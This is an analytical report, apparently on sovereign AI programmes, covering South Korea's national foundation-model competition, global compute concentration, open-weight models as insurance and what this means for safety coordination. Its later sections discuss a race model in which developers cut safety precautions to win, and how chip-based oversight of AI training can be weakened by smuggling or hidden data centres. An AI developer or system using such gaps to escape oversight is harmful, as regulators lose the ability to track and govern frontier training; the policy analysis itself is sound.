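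The blueprint would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Europe would have to multiply its stock about 350-fold in four years to triple its share. World growth may well slow before then, but seven gigafactories would still provide only a small part of the increase. Private companies would have to provide most of it, and those with enough money are mainly American.

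## South Korea: training national models from scratch

South Korea pays companies to train very large new models and eliminates teams in stages. Many other governments that want their own AI adapt foreign open-weight models or subsidise small domestic ones. Because South Korea is rich and has experienced engineers and large technology companies, its results show roughly how close to the frontier a middle power can get with about a thousand chips per team.

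### The competition

The science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted models with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones. A company leads each competing consortium, with universities and smaller firms as partners.

| Date | Decision |
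|---|---|
| August 2025 | The ministry selects teams led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the search company's cloud arm Naver Cloud, the games company's AI arm NC AI, and the start-up Upstage |
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI go out |
| February 2026 | The start-up Motif Technologies takes a vacant place |
| August 2026 | Motif goes out |
| February 2027 (planned) | The ministry chooses two finalists from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage |

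The state's main contribution is computing power. It provided each team with about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. An official put the rental value of the second-half chips at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). The whole project costs 530 billion won, or about $395 million, according to the news site Wikitree (2026, *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스*). Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in under four days in the third quarter of 2026.

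### What counted as "from scratch"

The project required teams to develop their own models rather than fine-tune foreign ones. In January 2026 a dispute broke out over how much foreign material such a model could contain.

The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The evidence was a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between some of the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale numbers as they pass through the network. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. But normalisation weights are mostly positive and similar in size, so even unrelated models can score highly. For two unrelated lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ:

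cosine similarity ≈ μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²)

A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a result of 0.96. Upstage showed its training logs in public, and its accuser apologised.

The complaint against Naver Cloud was better founded. Its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had chosen a proven component for compatibility. The ministry ruled that teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them themselves. It eliminated Naver for this reason, although Naver's score would have been high enough to advance.

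This rule gives Korean companies control over the finished model, but they still benefit from what American and Chinese developers publish. SK Telecom's first model in the competition, A.X K1, uses an attention mechanism from DeepSeek, and its developers used open-weight models to write some of the training data. For its successor, A.X K2, they used "stronger open-source models" alongside their own, and took much of the English text from a collection that Nvidia had published. A Korean model can therefore have no foreign weights and still be trained on foreign models' output.

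### A.X K1

Cheon, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A.X K1 Technical Report*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. They trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a fiftieth of 10²⁶ and about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K3, but nearly three times the estimate for Sarvam's larger model.

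The team had planned to use 1,024 H200s for 75 days. In early tests each chip ran at 95 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of its peak, partly because communication between servers was slow. The engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips and switched much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which raised the speed to 302 trillion. That was below the planned 384 trillion, so they expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips after several days. Pretraining took about 73 days. At the improved speed, the larger cluster would need nearly seven years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

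Cheon and colleagues compare A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models from August and September 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.6. It beat both in competition mathematics but trailed both in graduate-level science and in tasks with long documents. Stronger models were available by January 2026, when SK Telecom published its results:

| Test, percent correct | A.X K1 | DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight, December 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (closed, November 2025) |
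|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 89.8 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 74.0 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 8.6 | 25.1 | 37.5 |

Each developer reported its own scores, so small differences mean little, but the gap in expert knowledge is too large for self-reporting to explain. Cheon and colleagues attribute their model's shortfalls mainly to limited compute.

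### A year behind, or further

SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, performed much better than A.X K1 with less compute. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it has 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active. SK Telecom pretrained it on about 8.2 trillion tokens with 512 B200s in about 70 days, using about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth less than for A.X K1. In SK Telecom's tests, the score rose from 8.3 to 27.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 1.0 to 45.8 percent on a very hard mathematics test.

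The company credits better data and changes to the model's design. It had gathered 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but lacked the compute and time to train on all of it, so it kept the most useful half. Stronger models generated some of the new data, which probably helped too.

A.X K2 scored 85.6 on GPQA Diamond and 27.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, close to the 85.7 and 24.8 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025. SK Telecom was therefore about a year behind the frontier on exam questions, and further behind on agent work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, A.X K2 scored 36.0 percent, against 65.9 percent for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot has since replaced.

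Motif came closest to the frontier. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of models from Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). The ministry called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China. But no Korean model came near 56.9, which is 95 percent of Claude Fable 5's July score and a mark that Kimi K3 narrowly passed.

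The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The Artificial Analysis index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only 4 points in the evaluation. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user reviews, and officials said Motif had done less well on usability.

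Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores, but the same three teams remained in the competition in October.

The decision makes sense if the aim is to produce services that Koreans will use. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* that Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argues that giving a foreign index more than 20 to 30 percent of the marks would direct the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. But ending support for the team with the strongest model is strange for a country trying to reach the frontier. LG had made its model much larger for this round, arguing that small models could not close the gap, but it still came last on the index.

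### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

The government has since accepted that the competition spreads its resources too thinly. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that 1,000 GPUs per team could not produce a frontier-level model (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). A cluster of 1,000 B200 GPUs running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about three and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

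A separate frontier project is expected to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won will go to training data. The state will take a stake in return, and private investors must add their own money.

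Nvidia rates each Rubin GPU at about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would match about 40,000 H100s, which is the minimum for a large European gigafactory at opening. They could complete 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. The budget is about $285,000 per GPU, eight times Colossus's hardware cost per chip. Newer chips cost more, and the budget probably also covers servers, networking and operation.

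The data are expensive too. The 800 billion won should buy about 1 trillion high-quality tokens, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026). That is about $600 per million tokens, 40 times what Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output. At this price, the government is presumably paying for licensed or expert-written material rather than model-generated text.

An opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. That is a quarter of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The lawmaker also warned that the project could give one group a monopoly. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the ministry had first planned to give the work to the competition's two finalists. 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"* that the ministry switched to an open call to avoid accusations of favouritism.

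Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies. The goal is a model comparable to China's best, including its open models. The hardware should be sufficient, since 10,000 Rubin GPUs could supply the estimated pretraining compute of Kimi K3 in under three weeks. But Chinese developers will have advanced further by the time the Korean project produces a model, and they have more experience with large reinforcement learning runs. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the government should state its goal more clearly, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

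### Memory as bargaining power

South Korea is much stronger in chips than in models. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix had 62 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2025, Samsung had 17 percent, and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest. Nvidia's H200 needs six stacks of this memory, so the South Korean government could in principle disrupt much of the world's supply of AI chips, while India and the Gulf states have no comparable leverage.

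The threat would be hard to carry out. Demand for AI chips has lifted South Korea's exports and the earnings of Samsung and SK Hynix, according to CNA's *South Korea’s president vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). An export ban would damage the country's economy and send customers to Micron. The United States could also retaliate. It already restricts sales of Korean memory to China, which it can do because both companies use American equipment. They also need American permission to bring that equipment into their Chinese factories. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence as well.

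South Korea's memory industry may still help it win commercial deals. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country: up to 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, the SK group and the carmaker Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. That is more chips than Colossus held in March 2025, but they will be split among five owners, and many will be used for factories, robots and cloud services. Nvidia has an interest in good relations with its memory suppliers. But the UAE negotiated for 500,000 chips a year without a memory industry, so the Korean deal is weak evidence that memory gives South Korea special bargaining power.

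The June 2026 order is a better test because it cut off every foreign user, including South Koreans, despite their country's role in supplying memory chips. South Korea could more plausibly offer reliable memory supplies in exchange for guaranteed access to chips and models, though Washington could still break its promise.

Higher profits from memory chips also help to pay for AI by bringing in more tax, and the government's record 2027 budget proposal included 21.3 trillion won for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI", such as robots, as Jun (2026) reports in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*.

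South Korean companies such as FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage, and Rebellions also design accelerators for inference. These could help keep Korean models running if the supply of Nvidia chips stopped, but the national teams still use Nvidia chips for training. FuriosaAI also relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its main chip.

### What the programme bought

The clearest gain is in skills. SK Telecom's engineers tripled the speed of their chips during one project and then trained a better model with less compute. Several of the companies had built language models before 2025, so not all of their skill came from the programme, but it gave their teams practice at a scale that few groups outside the United States and China have attempted.

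The gain in Korean-language quality is small. A.X K1 beat both of its Chinese competitors on only one of five tests of Korean knowledge, by 0.3 percentage points. A.X K2 beat the best open-weight competitor by about 2 percentage points on two Korean tests and lost by about 2 on a third. SK Telecom did not include closed models in these comparisons. The company's tokeniser offers a larger advantage. It needs 35 percent fewer tokens for general Korean text than one of OpenAI's, which makes each answer cheaper.

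Data localisation has little to do with this advantage. SK Telecom collected 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean text by crawling the web, and a foreign developer could do much the same.

The models are already useful as a fallback. A.X K2 takes up about 690 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s. A ministry could keep using it if American companies withdrew their models. A Chinese open-weight model could serve the same purpose and would be better at many agent tasks, but the ministry would depend on a Chinese developer for updates and might distrust how the model was trained.

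The programme has not yet produced a model that most customers would choose over the best foreign ones. The government is trying to create demand with "AI for Everyone", a free chatbot and agent service that uses domestic models. It proposed 250 billion won for the service in 2027, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve 10 million people a day. 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* that companies and academics urged the government to be an early buyer of Korean AI after parliament's budget session on 2 December 2026. Without paying customers, the developers will need another subsidy for each new generation of models.

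## Whether these policies concentrate or disperse frontier capability

South Korea spends public money on training, the Gulf states on data centres and India on cheap computing time. The table compares these and the other cases with the United States.

| | Who owns the chips | Who operates the sites | Whose rules can cut off new chips | Largest known training run, in operations | Distance from the frontier in 2026 |
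|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies | American companies | Taiwan, which makes most of them | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | None |
| China | Chinese companies, which also rent abroad | Chinese companies | United States, for foreign chips | 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Kimi K3) | Three to eight months |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Mostly foreign tenants | Local and foreign companies | United States | 4 × 10²² (SEA-LION) | Depends on foreign open-weight models |
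| India | Indian companies, with Google and others to follow | Mostly Indian companies | United States | 7 × 10²³ (Sarvam) | More than a year |
| UAE | Mostly American companies, under the reported terms | OpenAI, Oracle and G42 | United States | 5 × 10²⁴ (K2-V2) | At least 21 points |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain and American companies | Humain and American companies | United States | None known (ALLaM adapts Meta's Llama) | No comparable score |
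| European Union | Public bodies, Mistral and American cloud companies | The same | United States | 9 × 10²⁴ (Mistral Large 3) | At least 21 points |
| South Korea | Korean companies and the state | Korean companies | United States | 2 × 10²⁴ (A.X K1) | 13 points |

The points are differences from Claude Fable 5's score on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-2026. Most of the training figures are rough estimates, and Epoch AI labels its figure for xAI's Grok 4 "speculative". Most of the differences between countries are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were off by a factor of two or three.

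### Four kinds of dispersal

Frontier AI could disperse in four ways: more countries could host the chips, control them, train frontier models, or run capable models. A project can do one of these without the others. For example, Stargate UAE will put a very large cluster in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

AI chips are not becoming much more evenly distributed between countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of AI compute, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave the United States with 69 percent, close to its 72 percent share of the AI compute acquired since 2022. The forecast measures compute by electrical power, which overstates China's share of performance because its chips do less computation per watt.

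Control of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Frontier training has spread to China but hardly any further. In a chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models.

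The ability to run a capable model has spread the most. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

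### Many projects, few large budgets

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China since December 2022. To qualify, a project needs a documented government commitment and a material contribution, such as money, land or computing time. It must also aim to strengthen domestic AI as a national asset and involve real infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to infrastructure or $250,000 to a model or dataset. The computers must be in the country or region, but a foreign company can supply and run them.

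The first edition of CNAS's count, from April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, and older accounts still use its figures. The August update, with data to June, covers 184 projects in 67 countries, but 40 percent of those countries have only one project.

Investment in sovereign AI is concentrated in far fewer countries than projects are. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, so they do not measure how much capacity exists.

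Budgets are also a poor guide to how many chips a project has. The index lists Abu Dhabi's government cloud at $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. That is up to $885,000 per GPU, about 25 times Colossus's hardware cost per chip, so most of the budget must pay for other things or for later expansion.

Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all projects openly rely on an American company.

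Since the April edition, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent. This could mean that governments are becoming more independent, or that newer projects have not yet chosen their suppliers. Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million computing centre in Galicia, lists only Spanish and EU partners. Its entry does not specify the accelerators, but they will probably be American. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

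### What happens when many programmes share the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has 72 percent and China 10 percent, everyone else has about 3 million. Most of these chips serve private customers. Suppose governments could direct a tenth of them, or 300,000, to national models. At 40 percent of peak speed, each programme would need this long for a training run:

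| Programmes sharing the chips | H100-equivalents each | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 10 days | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 30,000 | 14 weeks | 16 months |
| 67 | About 4,500 | 21 months | 9 years |

One joint programme could train on the scale of Grok 4 and have most of the year left for experiments. Ten programmes could each do a training run of 10²⁶ operations but little else. With 67 programmes, every model would be out of date before it was finished. Real programmes often divide their chips further, as India's does.

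Splitting researchers and compute among ten teams also slows research. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, the exponents for researchers and compute add up to 1, so a programme with a tenth of each advances at a tenth of the pace. The teams could recover some of this loss by sharing their results, but national champions have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the leaders buy most of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips it makes with Google equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than three times the combined minimum final size of all seven European gigafactories.

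Factories can make only so many chips in a year, and buyers compete for them. IFP, an American think tank, says Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. It argues that the 250,000 H200s made for China had probably taken capacity from American customers. By the same reasoning, a chip sold to Saudi Arabia or South Korea may mean one fewer for American buyers, which gives the US government a reason to limit exports even to friendly countries.

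### Why the frontier stays concentrated

The leading companies' better models bring in revenue that buys compute for their next models. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 190 times what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that even China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

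Skilled people are also scarce. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 researchers can build and advance frontier models. Most work for a few American companies, some of which have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A government can order chips for delivery next year, but Späth thinks training such a researcher takes about a decade.

Export controls add to the concentration, mainly by holding back China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei obtained ten times China's entire usable domestic supply of memory through smuggling in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

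Smuggling has weakened the export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Without smuggling, the American lead would be considerably larger.

Export controls explain much less of the gap in India or Europe. Companies there can generally buy Nvidia chips if they have the money, but most don't have enough customers to justify a frontier-scale order. Removing all American controls would do very little for Mistral, though it would help Chinese developers a great deal.

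### Why capability spreads anyway

The compute needed to match an older frontier model falls quickly. In an earlier forecast, CNAS expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, but it also expected the cost of training a model to any given level of capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year.

Newer models support the second part of that forecast. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ training operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. The difference in scores is within the margin of error. The training estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi may have learned from the outputs of American models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how fast training methods improved.

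Several national programmes have the resources for a run of that size. The UAE used almost as much compute for K2-V2, and SK Telecom used about a third as much for A.X K1. They therefore trail the frontier for other reasons too, probably including weaker data and less experience with reinforcement learning.

Controls can also encourage substitutes for American products. China's purchases of Huawei chips, Europe's preference for European cloud software and South Korea's rule against foreign weights all create customers for these substitutes. So far, only China's substitutes include both competitive models and large numbers of accelerators.

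### Open-weight models as insurance

A government that fears another cut-off can host an open-weight model on domestic servers without training its own. Kimi K3 needs at least two servers with eight H200s each, which would cost about $560,000 at Colossus's price per chip. Those 16 chips could handle the average load of about 33,000 health workers, each using 20,000 tokens a day. Covering a whole public administration would take hundreds or thousands of chips, which many countries could still afford.

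A model well below the frontier can be enough for some work. Switzerland trained one such model, Apertus, from scratch. The canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

This insurance loses value over time. If a country holds a model four months behind the frontier and gets no updates, the model will be 16 months behind a year later. The insurance offers the least protection in cyber-defence, where open-weight models start further behind and an attacker may have the newest model. The servers running the model also wear out, and the country needs access to foreign chips to replace them.

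Most countries also depend on other developers' decisions to publish model weights. Of the 25 national model projects in the CNAS index that disclose which model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, reports that Meta's AI chief called the company's newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form. Chinese models are an obvious replacement, and national projects in six countries already use them.

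In October 2026 China showed that it could limit this supply by publishing a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, whose export it would ban or restrict. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that China could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain leading capabilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it over that threshold.

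According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the rules would cover running Chinese models on foreign servers. A social media account linked to Chinese state television said they would not cover foreigners who use the models through websites, apps or other online connections. The rules would therefore restrict the kind of access that better protects a foreign government from being cut off, since China could switch off an online service in minutes but cannot recall weights from a server in Jakarta.

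The draft does not end open release. The same account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop open releases later. A cautious government would download good models as they appear and test that it can run them, because later models may not be available.

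### Can only two states control the supply chain?

García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, argue that only the United States and China can approach control of everything AI needs, from minerals to models. They call everyone else's position the "N-2 problem" because, in a world of N states, all but two depend on one or both of the leaders. They rate seven economies on eleven layers of the supply chain. The EU is weak or emerging on nine and leads on one, chipmaking equipment, almost entirely because of ASML.

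Their ratings are qualitative, with only four grades, but the main pattern fits the cases in the table. Späth similarly concludes that the United States and China compete for the frontier while other countries compete for better terms of dependence. Späth draws a more reassuring lesson from this, that most of what those other countries want from AI does not require a frontier model of their own.

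Even the two leaders, the United States and China, depend on supply chains they do not fully control. CNAS notes that the United States relies on foreign chip factories and equipment. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The argument that the two countries control frontier AI therefore holds better as a claim about who can compete at the frontier than about who is self-sufficient.

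García-Herrero and Dutta want the other countries to pool computing power and specialise. Contributions would include chip manufacturing from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and regulation from the EU. The proposal is modelled on Airbus, whose members built different parts of the same aircraft instead of each trying to match Boeing. During a cut-off, members could move essential services to the shared computers and negotiate without facing an emergency, but the group would not be independent.

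That is a much easier target than a frontier model, and EuroHPC's shared supercomputers show that governments can buy machines together. A frontier effort would need the arrangement in the first row of the table of shared chips, with one site or a few linked ones, one main developer, and governments willing to pay for a data centre in another country. The EU's gigafactory rules instead keep each government's money at home. García-Herrero and Dutta also concede that Airbus was unusually successful, and that a member with enough computing power of its own would be tempted to stop sharing it.

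## What concentration and dispersal mean for coordination on safety

An agreement on AI safety has to bind everyone who can build a dangerous model, so it should be easier to reach while only a few companies in two countries can build one. This holds only if those companies are willing to slow down, and a simple mathematical model shows why they might not be.

### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

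score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins the race. Its AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the harder it is to win by cutting corners.

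Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

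s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With many rivals, a team has little chance of winning safely, so it loses little by gambling. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
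|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. So does more knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. But extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. When the relative importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team that gambled is less likely to win.

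The model leaves out a great deal. In it, all teams feel the same enmity towards each other and choose their safety levels at the same time. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the paper suggested adding a government regulator, and pointed out that developers need some safety for their AI to be useful at all. The model also has a single winner, whereas the lead in real AI development changes hands every few months. Only that winner can cause a disaster, but in reality an attacker could do so with a published AI model that is well behind the frontier.

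In the model, all the teams also draw their capability from the same range, but most national AI programmes are not in the same range as the leading companies. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to skip a safety test for fear of losing to India's Sarvam. So although 67 countries have sovereign AI projects, the race is between three American companies and the strongest Chinese ones.

### The dangers of having few developers

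A company or government that controlled the only frontier models would have less reason to rush than one with rivals. But it could use those models for surveillance, cyberattacks or blackmail, and nobody else would have comparable tools to resist.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie argue that AI could make authoritarian governments less dependent on workers and soldiers, who may demand rights or refuse orders. These governments also tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster, so they may miss warnings about dangerous AI. They conclude that democracies should stay ahead in AI. However, a democratic government with a monopoly on frontier AI would also depend less on its citizens, and its courts and legislature might struggle to restrain it.

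Concentration also creates single points of failure. In June 2026 one letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. If most banks and hospitals relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. Outsiders can find flaws that the developer has missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5.

The dangers of concentration and those of dispersal conflict over how many developers there should be, but not over how many organisations should be able to inspect the developers' work. Inspection is also much cheaper than training.

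### Chips as a means of oversight

The standard argument for overseeing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare chips with data, algorithms and trained models, and find chips the easiest to govern because of four properties:

| Property | How it helps a regulator | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
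| Detectable | Frontier training needs thousands of chips and a lot of power in one place | Smuggling, and training spread over several sites |
| Excludable | A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, while anyone can copy software | Chinese-made chips, and published weights that run on a few servers |
| Countable | Regulators can measure and verify computing power | Better algorithms, which get more capability from each operation |
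| Made by few firms | Rules for a handful of companies reach nearly every advanced chip | A second supply chain in China |

Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, to steer chips towards beneficial projects and to enforce safety rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, reports from cloud companies about very large customers, and hardware that would start a risky training run only with the consent of several parties. They call these ideas exploratory and disagree about which would be desirable.

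This kind of oversight would continue even if the supply chain split. If Chinese factories supplied a large share of the world's AI chips, Beijing would have the same power over those chips that Washington has over Nvidia's. An agreement would then need both governments, but any serious agreement on frontier AI already does. Smuggling is a bigger problem, because neither government has a reliable record of where smuggled chips are. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, the smuggled chips in China would be enough for a frontier training run.

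Large data centres may also become harder to see. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could hide a site underground, though at a much higher cost. The UAE is considering underground halls as protection from missiles, and these would also hide its computers from satellites.

Foreign operation of data centres can help the operator's home government oversee AI development and make oversight harder for the host government. Richardson and colleagues argue that the companies that run data centres could keep records, check developers' promises about their use of compute and enforce rules. They could do this even for chips exported years ago, which a ban on new sales does not affect. American companies operate about half, by investment, of the data centres outside the United States in their sample, so the US government could monitor much of other countries' AI development through them. A host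 government can inspect the building, but the customer records may be held in the United States.

Export controls already produce some of these records, such as reports on the chips that American companies bring into Malaysia. But the reports go to the US government, which has no duty to share them with the host country or an international body. The reports also help the government enforce its trade restrictions, which gives Chinese companies a reason to avoid being counted.

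### When strong models fall below the threshold

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10²⁶, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

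| Model | Estimated training operations | Above the EU line | Above the Californian line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The problem is clearest in the last row, where Kimi K2.5 performed about as well as GPT-5 but the EU's presumption applies only to GPT-5. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also fall below the Californian threshold. All the figures in the table are outside estimates, and K3's true figure could be on the other side of the EU threshold.

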